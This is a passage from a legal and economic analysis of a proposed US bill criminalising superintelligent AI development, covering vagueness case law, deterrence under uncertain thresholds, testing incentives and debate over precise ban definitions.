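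Under that decision, a criminal law must be definite enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids, and it must not encourage arbitrary or discriminatory enforcement. The Court considered the second requirement more important. A legislature has to give police, prosecutors and juries at least "minimal guidelines", and California had given none. The state's lawyers said that a jogger without identification might satisfy the law by giving a name and address, or might have to answer questions about the route, depending on the officer.

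S. 5493 would give prosecutors this kind of discretion. One prosecutor might compare a model with typical adults, another might compare it with the best experts, and they could reach opposite conclusions. An administration could also choose the comparison based on whether it liked the company.

A promise to enforce a vague law sensibly would probably not save it. In *Chicago v. Morales* (1999), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a city ordinance that let police order a group to move on if it included a suspected gang member and was standing around "with no apparent purpose". Disobeying the order was a crime. The police department had told officers to enforce the ordinance only in certain areas, which it did not disclose. The Court still struck the ordinance down because it lacked minimal guidelines for enforcement. If the Justice Department announced that it would prosecute only the most dangerous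 AI projects, a court could object that the limit came from prosecutors and not from Congress.

### Stricter review when prison is possible

Courts demand more precision from criminal laws than from business regulations. In *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a record shop that also sold pipes and clips for holding marijuana cigarettes challenged an Illinois village's rule that shops needed a licence to sell items "designed or marketed for use" with illegal drugs. The Supreme Court upheld the rule, reasoning that business regulations usually cover a narrow subject and that a business can look up the law in advance or ask officials what it means. The Court also tolerates more uncertainty when the penalty is civil, because the consequences of a mistake are less severe.

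S. 5493 has features of both kinds of law. The largest AI companies can afford excellent lawyers, so a court might expect them to cope with some uncertainty. But if the statute doesn't specify which humans it refers to, no lawyer can find out by reading it, and a 20-year maximum sentence is a strong reason for the court to insist on clarity.

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be much safer from a vagueness challenge, because it imposes only civil fines, none of which depends on its loose definition of superintelligence. But Justice Neil Gorsuch has questioned whether courts should apply a more lenient vagueness test to civil laws, since some civil penalties are harsher than many criminal ones. A company facing the bill's fines of at least $1 million a day would no doubt make the same argument.

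### Johnson and the imaginary burglar

In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a 15-year minimum sentence that depends on earlier convictions for violent felonies, the same sentence that later came up in *Borden*. One clause counted a felony as violent if it involved "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Prosecutors applied the clause to Samuel Johnson's earlier conviction for possessing a short-barrelled shotgun.

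Under the Court's earlier rulings, judges had to ignore what the offender had done, imagine the ordinary case of the crime, and estimate how dangerous it would be. Justice Antonin Scalia asked what the ordinary case of witness tampering was, since someone might offer the witness a bribe, which is unlikely to hurt anybody, or threaten violence. Even if judges could agree on the ordinary case, the clause did not specify how much risk was enough. After trying to explain the clause in four earlier cases, the Court held that these two uncertainties together made it void.

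The Court extended this reasoning to immigration law in *Sessions v. Dimaya* (2018). The government wanted to deport James Dimaya, a permanent resident from the Philippines, for two burglaries. It relied on a clause covering felonies that by their nature involved "a substantial risk" of physical force. To apply it, judges would have had to decide whether the ordinary burglar breaks into an occupied house or an empty one. The Court struck the clause down five to four.

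*United States v. Davis* (2019) concerned two men who had robbed several petrol stations in Texas. A similar clause added years to the sentence of anyone who used a gun in a "crime of violence". The government proposed that juries consider the actual robbery rather than an ordinary one. The majority accepted that this would probably cure the vagueness, but held that the wording of the statute did not allow it, so Congress would have to write a new law.

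### Is the "human" in the bill imaginary?

S. 5493's performance test does not specify which humans or which domains to use for comparison, and these gaps are like those in *Johnson*. Nobody is a tax lawyer, a chemist and a Portuguese translator, so "human cognitive performance" across most domains cannot be the performance of any one person. If a court chose the median adult in each domain, it would be combining the performance of many people into that of one imaginary person.

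The analogy is weaker for the AI. In *Johnson*, the Court objected to judges guessing about a crime that nobody had committed, whereas a jury in a superintelligence case would consider an actual system and its test results. Scalia wrote that the decision did not cast doubt on laws that apply a standard like "substantial risk" to real-world conduct. Testers can also give real people the same questions they give the system.

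A law can also refer to an imaginary person and still be valid. Juries decide whether a driver was criminally negligent by asking what a reasonable person would have done. In obscenity cases, they have to consider how "the average person" would react to a film or magazine, and the Supreme Court has upheld prison sentences on that basis. Jurors can draw on their own experience in these cases, but few of them know how well the average person does at a technical subject such as organic chemistry.

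An older case, *Connally v. General Construction Co.* (1926), would help the defence more. MTSU cites it for the rule that a law is void if people "must necessarily guess at its meaning". The Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that required contractors on public building work to pay at least "the current rate" of wages in the locality or face fines and prison. The Court pointed out that wages in any area ranged from a minimum to a maximum, and that the law did not indicate which was the current rate. A contractor could look up those wages and still not know which one to use.

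Human ability also covers a range, and S. 5493 does not specify whether a model has to beat the median accountant, the best one or the typical adult. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), Scalia wrote that a law is not vague because a fact is hard to prove, but because of "indeterminacy of precisely what that fact is". The bill's missing benchmark is an indeterminacy of this kind. If the bill named the median accountant, it would still be hard to prove that a model beats that benchmark, but the reasonable doubt standard already deals with difficulties of proof.

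### The case for the bill

The government's best starting point would be *Nash v. United States* (1913), in which turpentine dealers argued that the criminal ban on unreasonable restraints of trade was too vague. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes replied that a man's fate often "depends on his estimating rightly" some matter of degree. Someone who causes a death may be guilty of murder, manslaughter or nothing, depending on how dangerous the act was. Refusing to enforce every law that uses a word like "reasonable" or "dangerous" would leave most of criminal law unenforced.

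The Constitution also allows some imprecision when a subject is hard to define. In *Kolender*, the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that due process does not require "impossible standards" of clarity, but considered greater precision practical in that case. Greater precision is also practical for part of S. 5493. Nobody can write a complete list of human abilities, but the sponsors could specify the median skilled adult or the best expert as the benchmark, as researchers at Google DeepMind did in 2023.

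A mental-state requirement can also help the government defend a law against a claim of vagueness. The Court relied on one in *McFadden* when it rejected such a claim about the law on imitation drugs, and it relied on one even more heavily in *Screws v. United States* (1945). Claude Screws, a Georgia sheriff, and two other officers had beaten Robert Hall, a handcuffed Black man, to death. Prosecutors charged them under a law against wilfully depriving people of their constitutional rights, whose scope is often disputed. The Court saved the law by reading "wilfully" to require an intent to take away a right that the law had already made definite. Three dissenting justices objected that a person can't wilfully do something if nobody knows what it is.

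Their objection applies more strongly to S. 5493, which, according to Reason, requires only recklessness. That requirement would do little to protect a developer who knows every score and is unsure only what the statute means by "human".

A court can also save a vague law by narrowing it. Jeffrey Skilling, a former chief executive of Enron, was tried partly for depriving the company's shareholders of his "honest services". In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited that phrase to bribes and kickbacks, and Skilling had taken neither. Most earlier prosecutions had concerned bribes or kickbacks, so the Court could argue that Congress had them in mind. There are no earlier prosecutions for building superintelligence, so a court would have to rely on the word's ordinary technical meaning. That would make the law clearer but exempt every model now on sale from the performance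 test.

Finally, the government could argue that some systems are superintelligent by any standard. If a model outperformed every living expert in every field, its developer could hardly claim not to know which humans the law meant as the comparison. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court held that people whose conduct a law clearly covers cannot object that it is vague as applied to others. That rule would defeat many challenges to the whole law, but not necessarily all.

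In *Johnson*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the idea that one clear example is enough to save a vague law. In *Kolender*, it had already cited *Lanzetta v. New Jersey* (1939) as a case in which it struck down a criminal law that might have had some valid uses. New Jersey had made it a crime to be a "gangster", with a maximum of 20 years in prison, the same as under the Sanders–Casar bill. Some people were obviously gangsters, but the Court found that the meaning of "gang" varied across dictionaries and works of sociology.

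The result may therefore depend on who brings the case. The government would prefer to defend the law against a company with an extremely capable system, while opponents would look for a company whose office assistant is only slightly above average. That company might be able to sue before being indicted. Lawson was able to sue because 15 stops in under two years showed a credible threat that officers would stop him again. To show a similar threat, an AI company could cite the sponsors' press release, which attributes banned traits to today's models.

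Developers who publish their models could also raise a free speech argument, because courts are more willing to strike down a whole law if it covers a substantial amount of protected expression. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. Model weights are a harder case because they are billions of numbers that nobody can read.

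### The disputed phrases

"Match or exceed", from the September summary, is the easiest wording to defend. People know what both verbs mean, and if a prosecutor can't show whether a model is slightly ahead of people or slightly behind, that is a problem of proof rather than vagueness.

Stan describes the test in S. 5493 as "most domains or tasks", which is weaker. "Most" is clear, but no one can work out most of an unknown total. The Oklahoma law in *Connally* raised a similar difficulty because it did not explain how large a "locality" was, so a contractor could reach a different wage by drawing a different boundary. Each of the 93 US attorneys, who run federal prosecutions around the country, could draw up a different list of domains. A court might solve this by requiring the prosecution to win on every sensible list, but then only very strong systems would be illegal.

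The summary's "broad range" doesn't even suggest a proportion. By itself, the phrase is probably no vaguer than "unreasonable restraint of trade", since a jury would be judging the breadth of a real set of results. But the summary also doesn't specify which human the AI is compared with. In *Johnson*, the Court objected to a combination of two uncertainties, so a court could reject "broad range" here but accept it in a law that named the human comparator.

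"Greatly accelerate" looks like the kind of matter of degree Holmes had in mind. If AI let a laboratory do ten years of research in one, nobody would dispute that it had greatly accelerated the work. But the bill does not specify what to measure, and Anthropic's acceleration could be about twofold or about tenfold depending on the measure. A company in that position could argue that the law is vague as applied to it, even if the law is clear enough for a company whose progress has sped up tenfold on every measure.

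The phrase most at risk of being too vague is "could lead to", which defines a precursor characteristic. *Colautti v. Franklin* (1979) concerned a Pennsylvania law that imposed duties on doctors performing abortions if the fetus was viable or if there was sufficient reason to believe it "may be viable". The Supreme Court could not tell what the second phrase added. Experts also disagreed about viability, and a doctor could be guilty of a crime because of an honest mistake. A recklessness requirement would make S. 5493 fairer than the Pennsylvania law, but experts disagree even more about the route to superintelligence than about fetal viability.

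The six listed traits do not necessarily make the phrase clearer. The clause in *Johnson* also followed a list, of burglary, arson, extortion and crimes involving explosives, which the Court found unhelpful because those crimes differ so much in how dangerous they are. S. 5493 likewise lists deceiving humans alongside automating AI research, though automating research is a far more direct route to superintelligence. A prosecutor could argue for almost anything as a seventh trait.

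However, a successful challenge to "could lead to" might change very little. After *Johnson*, burglary and the other listed crimes still counted towards the 15-year sentence, because the Court removed only the vague clause. If a court did the same with S. 5493, the six traits would remain.

Several of those traits, such as the capacity to deceive humans, are too broad rather than too vague. Vagueness doctrine does not prevent Congress from passing a clear law that covers too much. But a broad law can still lead to arbitrary enforcement, because prosecutors have to choose whom to charge if nearly every company is guilty. In *Kolender*, the U.S. Supreme Court quoted an 1876 warning about legislatures that set "a net large enough to catch all possible offenders" and leave the courts to decide who can be detained.

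### "Can easily be modified"

This phrase from the September summary by Sanders and Casar may no longer be in the bill, but the sponsors could restore it in January. Gun law suggests that courts would accept it, since federal law defines a firearm to include a weapon that someone "may readily" convert to fire a bullet.

*Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025) concerned kits for building guns without serial numbers at home. Manufacturers and gun owners challenged a 2022 rule in which the federal firearms bureau treated some kits as firearms. The Supreme Court held, seven to two, that the law allowed the bureau to cover at least some of them. A person who had never seen the "Buy Build Shoot" kit before used ordinary tools and online videos to assemble a working pistol from it in 21 minutes. The Court acknowledged that other kits might need too much work to qualify as firearms, and left those for later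 cases.

The Court decided whether the rule fitted the statute and did not rule on vagueness. But the bureau's rule shows how an official could make "easily" more definite. It lists eight factors, including the time, expertise, equipment and money the conversion needs.

Suppose a model outperforms people in 48 domains out of 100. Raising this to 55 is clearly easy if a customer can do it in seconds by switching on web search, and clearly hard if it takes $50 million of further training. A weekend of training on $2,000 worth of rented computers is harder to classify. In *United States v. Smith* (1973), a federal appeals court held that a gun was "readily" restorable even though the work would take eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. By that standard, a change that takes a weekend might well count as "readily" made.

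The comparison with guns fails in one respect, because a model can become easy to modify overnight if a stranger posts a free program for doing so. Everyone with a copy of the model would then have an illegal system without having changed it, although a mental-state requirement would protect those who did not know about the program.

### The rule of lenity

Courts can apply the rule of lenity, a less drastic remedy than striking a law down. If a criminal statute remains ambiguous after a court has tried the usual methods of interpretation, the defendant gets the benefit of the doubt. In *McBoyle v. United States* (1931), William McBoyle had been convicted under a law against moving stolen motor vehicles across state lines because he had arranged for someone to fly a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma. The law's definition of a vehicle ended with "any other self-propelled vehicle not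 designed for running on rails". The Supreme Court reversed the conviction because the word "vehicle" made people think of something that travels on land.

For S. 5493, the rule of lenity would favour measuring AI systems against the best expert rather than the typical adult, because fewer systems exceed the best expert. It would also favour a narrow reading of "automate" over one that covers any laboratory where AI does part of the work.

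The rule of lenity, which resolves ambiguity in criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, may not protect developers. In *Wooden v. United States* (2022), Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that lenity should rarely decide a case, because a judge who uses every available interpretive tool will nearly always find a best reading. Justice Neil Gorsuch replied that any reasonable doubt about the law's meaning should be resolved for the defendant. Under Kavanaugh's approach, a judge who learned that a law's sponsors had meant to act early might decide that its human benchmark is the typical adult, without applying lenity.

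### Letting an agency fill in the details

Congress could let an agency set the exact threshold. Since *United States v. Grimaud* (1911), the Supreme Court has allowed agencies to write rules that people can go to prison for breaking, as long as Congress itself makes breaking them a crime and sets the penalty.

Congress must also give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), Daniel and Lyrissa Touby had made a new drug called Euphoria. Congress had let the Attorney General ban a drug temporarily when necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Toubys argued that only Congress could create a crime. The Court was unsure whether criminal rules needed a stricter principle than other rules, but it unanimously upheld the law. The law required the Attorney General to consider the drug's pattern of abuse and risk to public health,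 and to publish notice 30 days before a ban.

*Touby* matters most for the pause in S. 5493, because the head of the new department could change the definition of "advanced" AI. A published number gives developers better notice than a phrase about human cognition. But Congress would have to tell the official what to consider when choosing the number, such as the danger a system poses. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), three justices wanted much tighter limits on this kind of delegation. The Court kept its lenient test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), by six votes to three.

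An agency without such power can only offer its opinion of what a criminal law means, and courts do not have to accept it. This is why the firearms bureau's new position on bump stocks failed in Michael Cargill's case. If the new department published guidance that "human" meant the median professional, a judge could decide that it meant something else. A company that relied on the guidance would probably have a defence, since courts are reluctant to punish people for following official advice.

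### Article 7 in the United Kingdom

British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament for vagueness. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they must interpret it to fit the European Convention on Human Rights as far as possible. If they can't, the higher courts may declare the Act incompatible with the Convention, but it stays in force unless Parliament or ministers change it.

Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishing people for something that was not a crime when they did it. The European Court of Human Rights also takes it to require that people can foresee what the law forbids, with a lawyer's help if necessary. Laws that regulate businesses can meet this standard fairly easily. In *Cantoni v. France* (1996), French courts had convicted a supermarket manager of selling medicines without being a pharmacist, because he sold products such as vitamin C and antiseptic. Other French courts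 had disagreed about whether such products were medicines. The European Court found no violation, because professionals should take special care to assess the risks of their business, and a good lawyer would have warned him that he risked prosecution.

An AI company that challenged the Sobel bill would probably get the same answer. The bill's central phrase, "serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom", is also no vaguer than some wording already in force. The National Security Act 2023, for example, allows a life sentence for obtaining protected information for a purpose "prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom".

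## How an uncertain threshold changes what developers do

Even if the courts upheld an unclear definition of superintelligence, developers would have to decide what to build before any judge had explained it. In theory, an unclear law can make companies either more cautious or bolder than lawmakers intended. S. 5493 has never been in force, so the evidence about its effect comes from other laws.

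### Stopping short or going past

The standard economic analysis is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986). *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) works through the mathematics using the example of a railway whose sparks might set fire to nearby fields. The railway earns more if it runs more trains and spends less on preventing sparks, but it has to choose how much risk to take before it knows how much a court will allow.

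A developer choosing how capable to make an AI system has a similar problem. If x is the system's capability, B(x) is the benefit to the developer, p(x) is the chance of conviction and S is the cost of being convicted, the developer will choose x to maximise:

B(x) − p(x) × S

When the threshold is uncertain, a developer may escape punishment for a system that crosses it, which encourages the developer to make the system more capable. But each reduction in capability lowers the chance of conviction, which is a reason to stop early.

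Suppose capability, x, runs from 0 to 100 and the developer's benefit in millions of dollars is 20x − 0.1x², so each extra point is worth a little less than the last. The court is equally likely to set the threshold anywhere between 60 and 100, and a conviction costs the developer $500 million. The last two columns show the expected profit.

| Capability | Benefit ($m) | Chance that the system is illegal | Profit if courts convict every offender ($m) | Profit if courts convict one in ten ($m) |
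|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 840 | 0% | 840 | 840 |
| 70 | 910 | 25% | 785 | 898 |
| 80 | 960 | 50% | 710 | 935 |
| 90 | 990 | 75% | 615 | 953 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100% | 500 | 950 |

If every offender is convicted, the developer does best by stopping at 60, which is 20 points below the middle of the range. If only one in ten is convicted, it does best by stopping at about 94.

A clear line at 80 would stop the developer at 80 in both cases. Even with a one-in-ten chance of conviction, going past the line would gain at most $40 million and cost $50 million on average.

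The court in this example is as likely to draw the line too high as too low, but the errors do not cancel out. Calfee and Craswell showed that even unbiased errors can affect behaviour. Richard Posner, a leading scholar of law and economics, had suggested in 1977 that only biased errors do.

They also corrected a common rule for setting penalties, which is to multiply the penalty by ten if only one offender in ten is caught. For a fixed penalty, that works when people have only two options, such as whether or not to commit murder. A developer can choose any level of capability, so what matters is how fast the chance of conviction rises with each extra point. At 80, one more point is worth about $4 million and adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance that the system is illegal. If every offender is convicted, the penalty that makes the developer stop at 80 is therefore:

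$4 million ÷ 0.025 = $160 million

The $500 million penalty is more than three times as high, so the developer stops at 60. If courts convict only one offender in ten, the penalty would have to be $1.6 billion to make the developer stop at 80. Congress would have to set the penalty without knowing which of these figures was more accurate.

### Prison and forced dissolution

A company can often protect its staff against fines, but not against prison. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, lets a company pay an officer's criminal fines and legal fees if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct was unlawful. An engineer with a 1% chance of a ten-year sentence faces, on average, about five weeks in prison, and may refuse to work on a project that the company considers well worth the risk. The company could offer higher pay, but Calfee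 and Craswell show that people who dislike risk stay further below an uncertain legal threshold.

Experience with price-fixing suggests that executives fear prison more than fines. Scott Hammond, who ran criminal enforcement in the US Justice Department's antitrust division, said that investigators had found cartels that operated abroad but stayed out of the United States because their members feared prison. However, prosecutors have an interest in saying that prison deters, and nobody can count the cartels it may have prevented.

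Forced dissolution, the "corporate death penalty" in the September summary, would give a large company a strong reason to stop well short of the line, because it could lose everything for crossing it by a single point. Calfee and Craswell found that companies have no reason to be overcautious if penalties start near zero for a slight violation and rise with the harm. A judge can give a short prison sentence for a narrow violation, but cannot scale down dissolution in the same way. Dissolution also gives a company that has already crossed the line no reason to go back, unless doing so makes conviction less likely. It does little to deter a start-up that is about to run out of money.

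A company may withdraw lawful services to avoid the risk of criminal liability, as the classified advertising website Craigslist did in 2018. That March, Congress passed FOSTA, which made it a crime to run a website with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 if the operator recklessly disregards the fact that the site contributed to sex trafficking. Within days, Craigslist closed its US personals section, including advertisements from people who only wanted a date. It said it could not take the risk "without jeopardizing all our other services".

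The US Government Accountability Office's *Sex Trafficking* (2021) reports that prosecutors had used the new offence only once by March 2021. Fear of a law can therefore change what a company does even if hardly anyone is prosecuted. But Craigslist gave up little revenue, since the personals were free. A company that has spent billions of dollars on a model would be less willing to abandon it.

### The incentive not to test

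If prosecutors have to prove that a developer knew what its model could do, testing the model can make an otherwise lawful sale a crime. Suppose a finished model has a one-in-five chance of having a banned trait, selling it would bring in $100 million, and a conviction would cost $1 billion. A developer that sells without testing keeps the whole $100 million, because it doesn't know about any banned trait. A developer that tests the model and withdraws it if it has the trait makes $80 million on average. Testing therefore reduces the developer's average revenue by $20 million, even if the test itself is free.

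A recklessness standard partly removes this incentive. If the developer knew about the one-in-five risk and sold the model anyway, it could be convicted without a test. With conviction certain whenever the trait is present, selling the untested model would lose an average of $100 million:

$100 million − (0.2 × $1 billion) = −$100 million

Testing is now clearly better. But a developer could avoid estimating the risk, for example by discouraging engineers from writing down what they expect a training run to produce. A test could also prove that the training run had already broken the law, and withdrawing the model would not undo that offence.

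Congress could require testing, since proving that a company skipped a test is easier than proving that it knew what the test would have shown. Companies could still test badly, for example by choosing a low reasoning setting, which sharply reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's score on questions about mathematics and rules.

AI companies would still do some testing, because good scores attract customers. They would probably keep publishing results that rank their models against rivals' and avoid comparing the models with people, which is the comparison that matters under the bill's performance test. They would also have little commercial reason to find out how well a model deceives its users.

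Patent law has produced this kind of deliberate ignorance. A US court can triple the damages against a company that wilfully infringes a patent. In *Ending Patent Law's Willfulness Game* (2003), Mark Lemley and Ragesh Tangri described how companies responded by telling their engineers not to read patents.

The evidence from environmental law is less clear. The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, report and correct their own violations. In *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004), Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that these self-reported violations were typically less serious than those the agency found itself. More of them concerned paperwork and fewer concerned emissions. Companies may have avoided looking for serious violations or kept quiet about them, but companies that check themselves may also have fewer serious violations to find.

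Jodi Short and Michael Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report themselves if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them. This suggests that self-testing works better when companies expect someone else to check. But an AI company might not know whether its test result was a violation, whereas an environmental auditor can usually compare a measurement with a published limit.

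### Which developers would be prosecuted

Prosecutors with limited staff would probably start with the most extreme cases, but this may not protect a developer near the line. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), which summarizes research by Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, reports that uncertainty harms companies when larger violations are more likely to lead to enforcement. A developer gains nothing from being far below the line if the court draws it much higher than expected, but looks like one of the worst offenders if the court draws it much lower.

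If almost every leading model has a banned trait, prosecutors would also have to choose which of the companies breaking the law to charge. A company might then gain more from staying on good terms with the administration than from limiting its models. A company charged for political reasons would struggle to challenge the prosecution. Under *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), it would have to show that prosecutors had spared similar companies and had acted for a forbidden reason, such as punishing it for criticising the president. With so few leading developers, it could easily name a rival with a similar model, but the motive would be much harder to prove.

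Official promises not to prosecute may not reassure companies either. A law that took effect in January 2025 allowed fines of up to $5,000 per user for app stores that carried TikTok. President Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it, but Apple and Google kept TikTok out of their US stores for more than three weeks, until the attorney general wrote to reassure them. Federal prosecutors usually have five years to bring criminal charges, so an AI company would also have to consider what the next president might do.

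### Small and open-weight developers

A large company can spread the cost of lawyers and testing over millions of customers, while a small one may have to abandon a project that is probably legal. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had a similar effect in 2018. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites' use of outside technology suppliers fell by 15% for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers, and market concentration rose by 17%. The overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, though it lasted longer in advertising.

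Small companies are also harder to deter with fines, because a company with $2 million cannot pay a fine of $500 million. The threat of prison can deter them where fines cannot, but it would also extend to a student who had downloaded a powerful model and could not afford a lawyer.

Open-weight developers, which publish their models for anyone to download, would have more reason to be cautious than companies that keep their models on their own servers. Prosecutors could test a published model without the developer's help, so conviction would be more likely. The developer also couldn't withdraw the copies if a court later set the threshold lower than expected. If the sponsors restored the phrase "can easily be modified", the developer would also have to predict what other people might add to the model.

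### Moving abroad

Developers could also respond by leaving the country. After FOSTA passed and the authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for sex advertisements, some operators moved their websites overseas, where US investigators found it harder to collect evidence, according to the Government Accountability Office.

Scientific research may be less mobile. In 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that US output in the field fell 35% to 40% below the expected level. Most of the shortfall came in the first two or three years. Elite universities and Americans who worked with foreign partners contributed much of the recovery. However, the policy restricted scientists' funding and did not threaten them with prison.

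An AI company would be harder to relocate than a website because it needs huge numbers of chips. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders said on 3 September that US policy should include export controls to prevent superintelligence from being built anywhere. Export controls could make relocation difficult, but they would not stop developers already abroad with their own chips.

### The case for and against deterring work near the line

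The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank whose funders include large technology companies, opposed the proposal on the day it was announced. Its president, Daniel Castro, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argued that more capable AI could speed up medical research and lower families' costs, while many of the worst risks "remain speculative". He wanted safety research and testing to continue alongside development. He also predicted that China would continue anyway, so the United States would lose its lead without removing the danger.

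Castro described the proposal as a "sweeping ban on future advances", which overstates what it would prohibit. A better specialised medical system could still be legal, for example. But if developers stop well short of an unclear line, they may abandon lawful and useful work, so the law could discourage more useful work than it prohibits. The benefits Castro expects are predictions, as are the catastrophes he doubts, and he did not estimate the size of either.

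Supporters can reply that discouraging work near the line is the purpose of the law. Sanders argued, in the statement Stan quotes, that slowing down is not enough with a cliff ahead. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, the OpenAI safety researcher who endorsed the bill, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Cappelletti). Casar told reporters that leaving the decision to companies' own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry" (Roll Call).

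The earlier example shows why someone worried about extinction might accept a lot of caution. Stopping at 60 instead of 80 costs the developer $120 million in benefits. If a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, stopping early is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about 1.2 in a million. This calculation leaves out what patients and customers would lose. It also assumes that nobody else builds the system, and Castro's point about China is strongest against that assumption.

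But an unclear law is a poor way to get that caution, because it restrains careful developers more than those who expect to escape conviction. If courts convict a third of offenders and the line is somewhere between 60 and 100, the developer in the example would go to about 79. With the same conviction rate and $500 million penalty but a clear line at 60, it would stop at 60.

Some companies might even prefer the clear line. Baker and Raskolnikov observe that large, well-advised companies are willing to accept less favourable rules as long as they are clear. In *Probabilistic Compliance*, Raskolnikov also finds that companies tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower.

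## Other ways to draft the offence

Sanders and Casar could replace the comparison to "human" performance with another test when they reintroduce their bill in January 2027. The new test should let developers know in advance whether they would be committing the offence. It should also depend on how dangerous a system is and be hard to evade. These aims often conflict. For example, a ban on AI systems whose names begin with "S" would be clear, but it would be unrelated to danger, and companies could evade it by choosing another name.

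### The LessWrong debate

Members of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, argued in September 2025 about how exact a ban needs to be. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* responded to TsviBT, who had asked whether fuzzy definitions of AGI are a problem "when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time". Murder, for example, depends on what the killer intended and believed. TsviBT also thought a ban could slow research even if people could evade it, because most researchers want to publish their work and have society approve of it.

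The lawyer who wrote the post replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter, but might not survive a mistake about AGI. The lawyer also expected that a ban would rely on fines, like the EU's AI Act, and that companies would treat them as a business cost. Multinationals already test the line between tax avoidance and tax evasion, and by the lawyer's rough guess they get away with 80% of what they attempt. The lawyer therefore called for strict liability and exact thresholds for precursor abilities, such as self-replication without help, large-scale resource acquisition and systematic deception.

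S. 5493 would make prison a possible penalty, which the lawyer did not expect. This weakens the case for strict liability, because the post accepts that the threat of prison gives people a strong reason to avoid conduct near an unclear legal line.

Harold, a commenter who works in Tokyo, defended leaving legal lines unclear. In Harold's experience, Japan's tax authority is much more willing than Western ones to punish a company that obeys the letter of the law but not its spirit. The authority publishes answers to questions from companies' lawyers, but does not consider itself bound by an answer that a company exploits in bad faith. Harold thought an AI regulator could work the same way. The lawyer worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects to another country.

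A US criminal court could not copy the Japanese approach. In William McBoyle's case, flying a stolen aeroplane to Oklahoma was clearly against the spirit of the law, but the Supreme Court reversed his conviction.

Another commenter wanted the leaders of the United States and China to list forbidden activities, add a catch-all ban on any new way of building superintelligence, and threaten joint military strikes to enforce both. A threat between governments doesn't need precise wording, but a prosecutor who relied on the catch-all in a US court would probably lose because the wording is too vague.

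### Strict liability and long sentences

The post cites three laws that impose liability without proof of intent: the EU's data protection law, EU product liability law and US export controls. None of them combines strict liability with a long prison term. The two European laws lead to fines or damages. US officials can fine an exporter without proving intent, but prosecutors have to prove that the exporter broke the law wilfully to get a prison sentence, which can be up to 20 years.

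A mental-state requirement protects people who do something prohibited by accident. Without one, the definition is their only protection, so they need to be able to tell in advance what it covers. Drink-driving law in England and Wales makes this possible with a numerical limit, which for decades has been 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath. Drivers can be sure of staying under it by not drinking. Police have normally not prosecuted drivers with readings below 40, because the machines make small errors. The maximum sentence is only six months.

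AI tests make errors too. Suppose a law bans any model that can complete at least half of a very large collection of tasks, and officials test models on a random sample of 400. A model that can complete 46% of the whole collection is legal. The standard error of its score is:

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 400) ≈ 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points

The model has about a 5% chance of scoring 50% or more by luck. If 20 developers each had a model like this, about one would fail the test despite obeying the law. A regulator could accept that error rate for a small fine and a second test, but it is far too high for a sentence of up to 20 years.

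### Where the nuclear analogy fails

The lawyer's model for exact thresholds is nuclear arms control. The post gives as examples 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, and the ban on nuclear tests of any size.

These lines are less like a criminal ban than the post suggests. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses the 8 kg and 25 kg figures to plan its inspections, because a country might be able to make a bomb from that much material. Owning more is not itself a violation, and Japan legally owns tens of tonnes of plutonium. The missile figures come from a voluntary agreement on exports. The treaty banning all nuclear tests is not in force and does not define a nuclear explosion.

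A bigger difference is that inspectors can weigh plutonium and agree on the result, but general ability has no natural unit. Testers have to choose tasks and decide how much each one counts, and the result can also change with a model's settings and tools. Physicists know roughly how much plutonium a bomb needs, but a commenter pointed out that nobody knows the "critical mass" for AGI.

Plutonium is also hard to obtain without anyone noticing. Another commenter contrasted this with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. About four months after OpenAI announced its first one, university researchers could add reasoning to an existing model for under $5,000.

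One commenter suggested using a formula for intelligence by Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the system and μ is an environment, such as a game. V is the total reward the system can expect in that environment. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. The sum covers every environment with limited rewards that a computer could simulate.

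Unlike a computing limit, this measure would not become outdated when developers found more efficient ways to train models. But no general method can calculate K, so a laboratory could only approximate the score and would have to choose which environments to include. The commenter also suspected that choosing a threshold score would be too hard.

### Listing features

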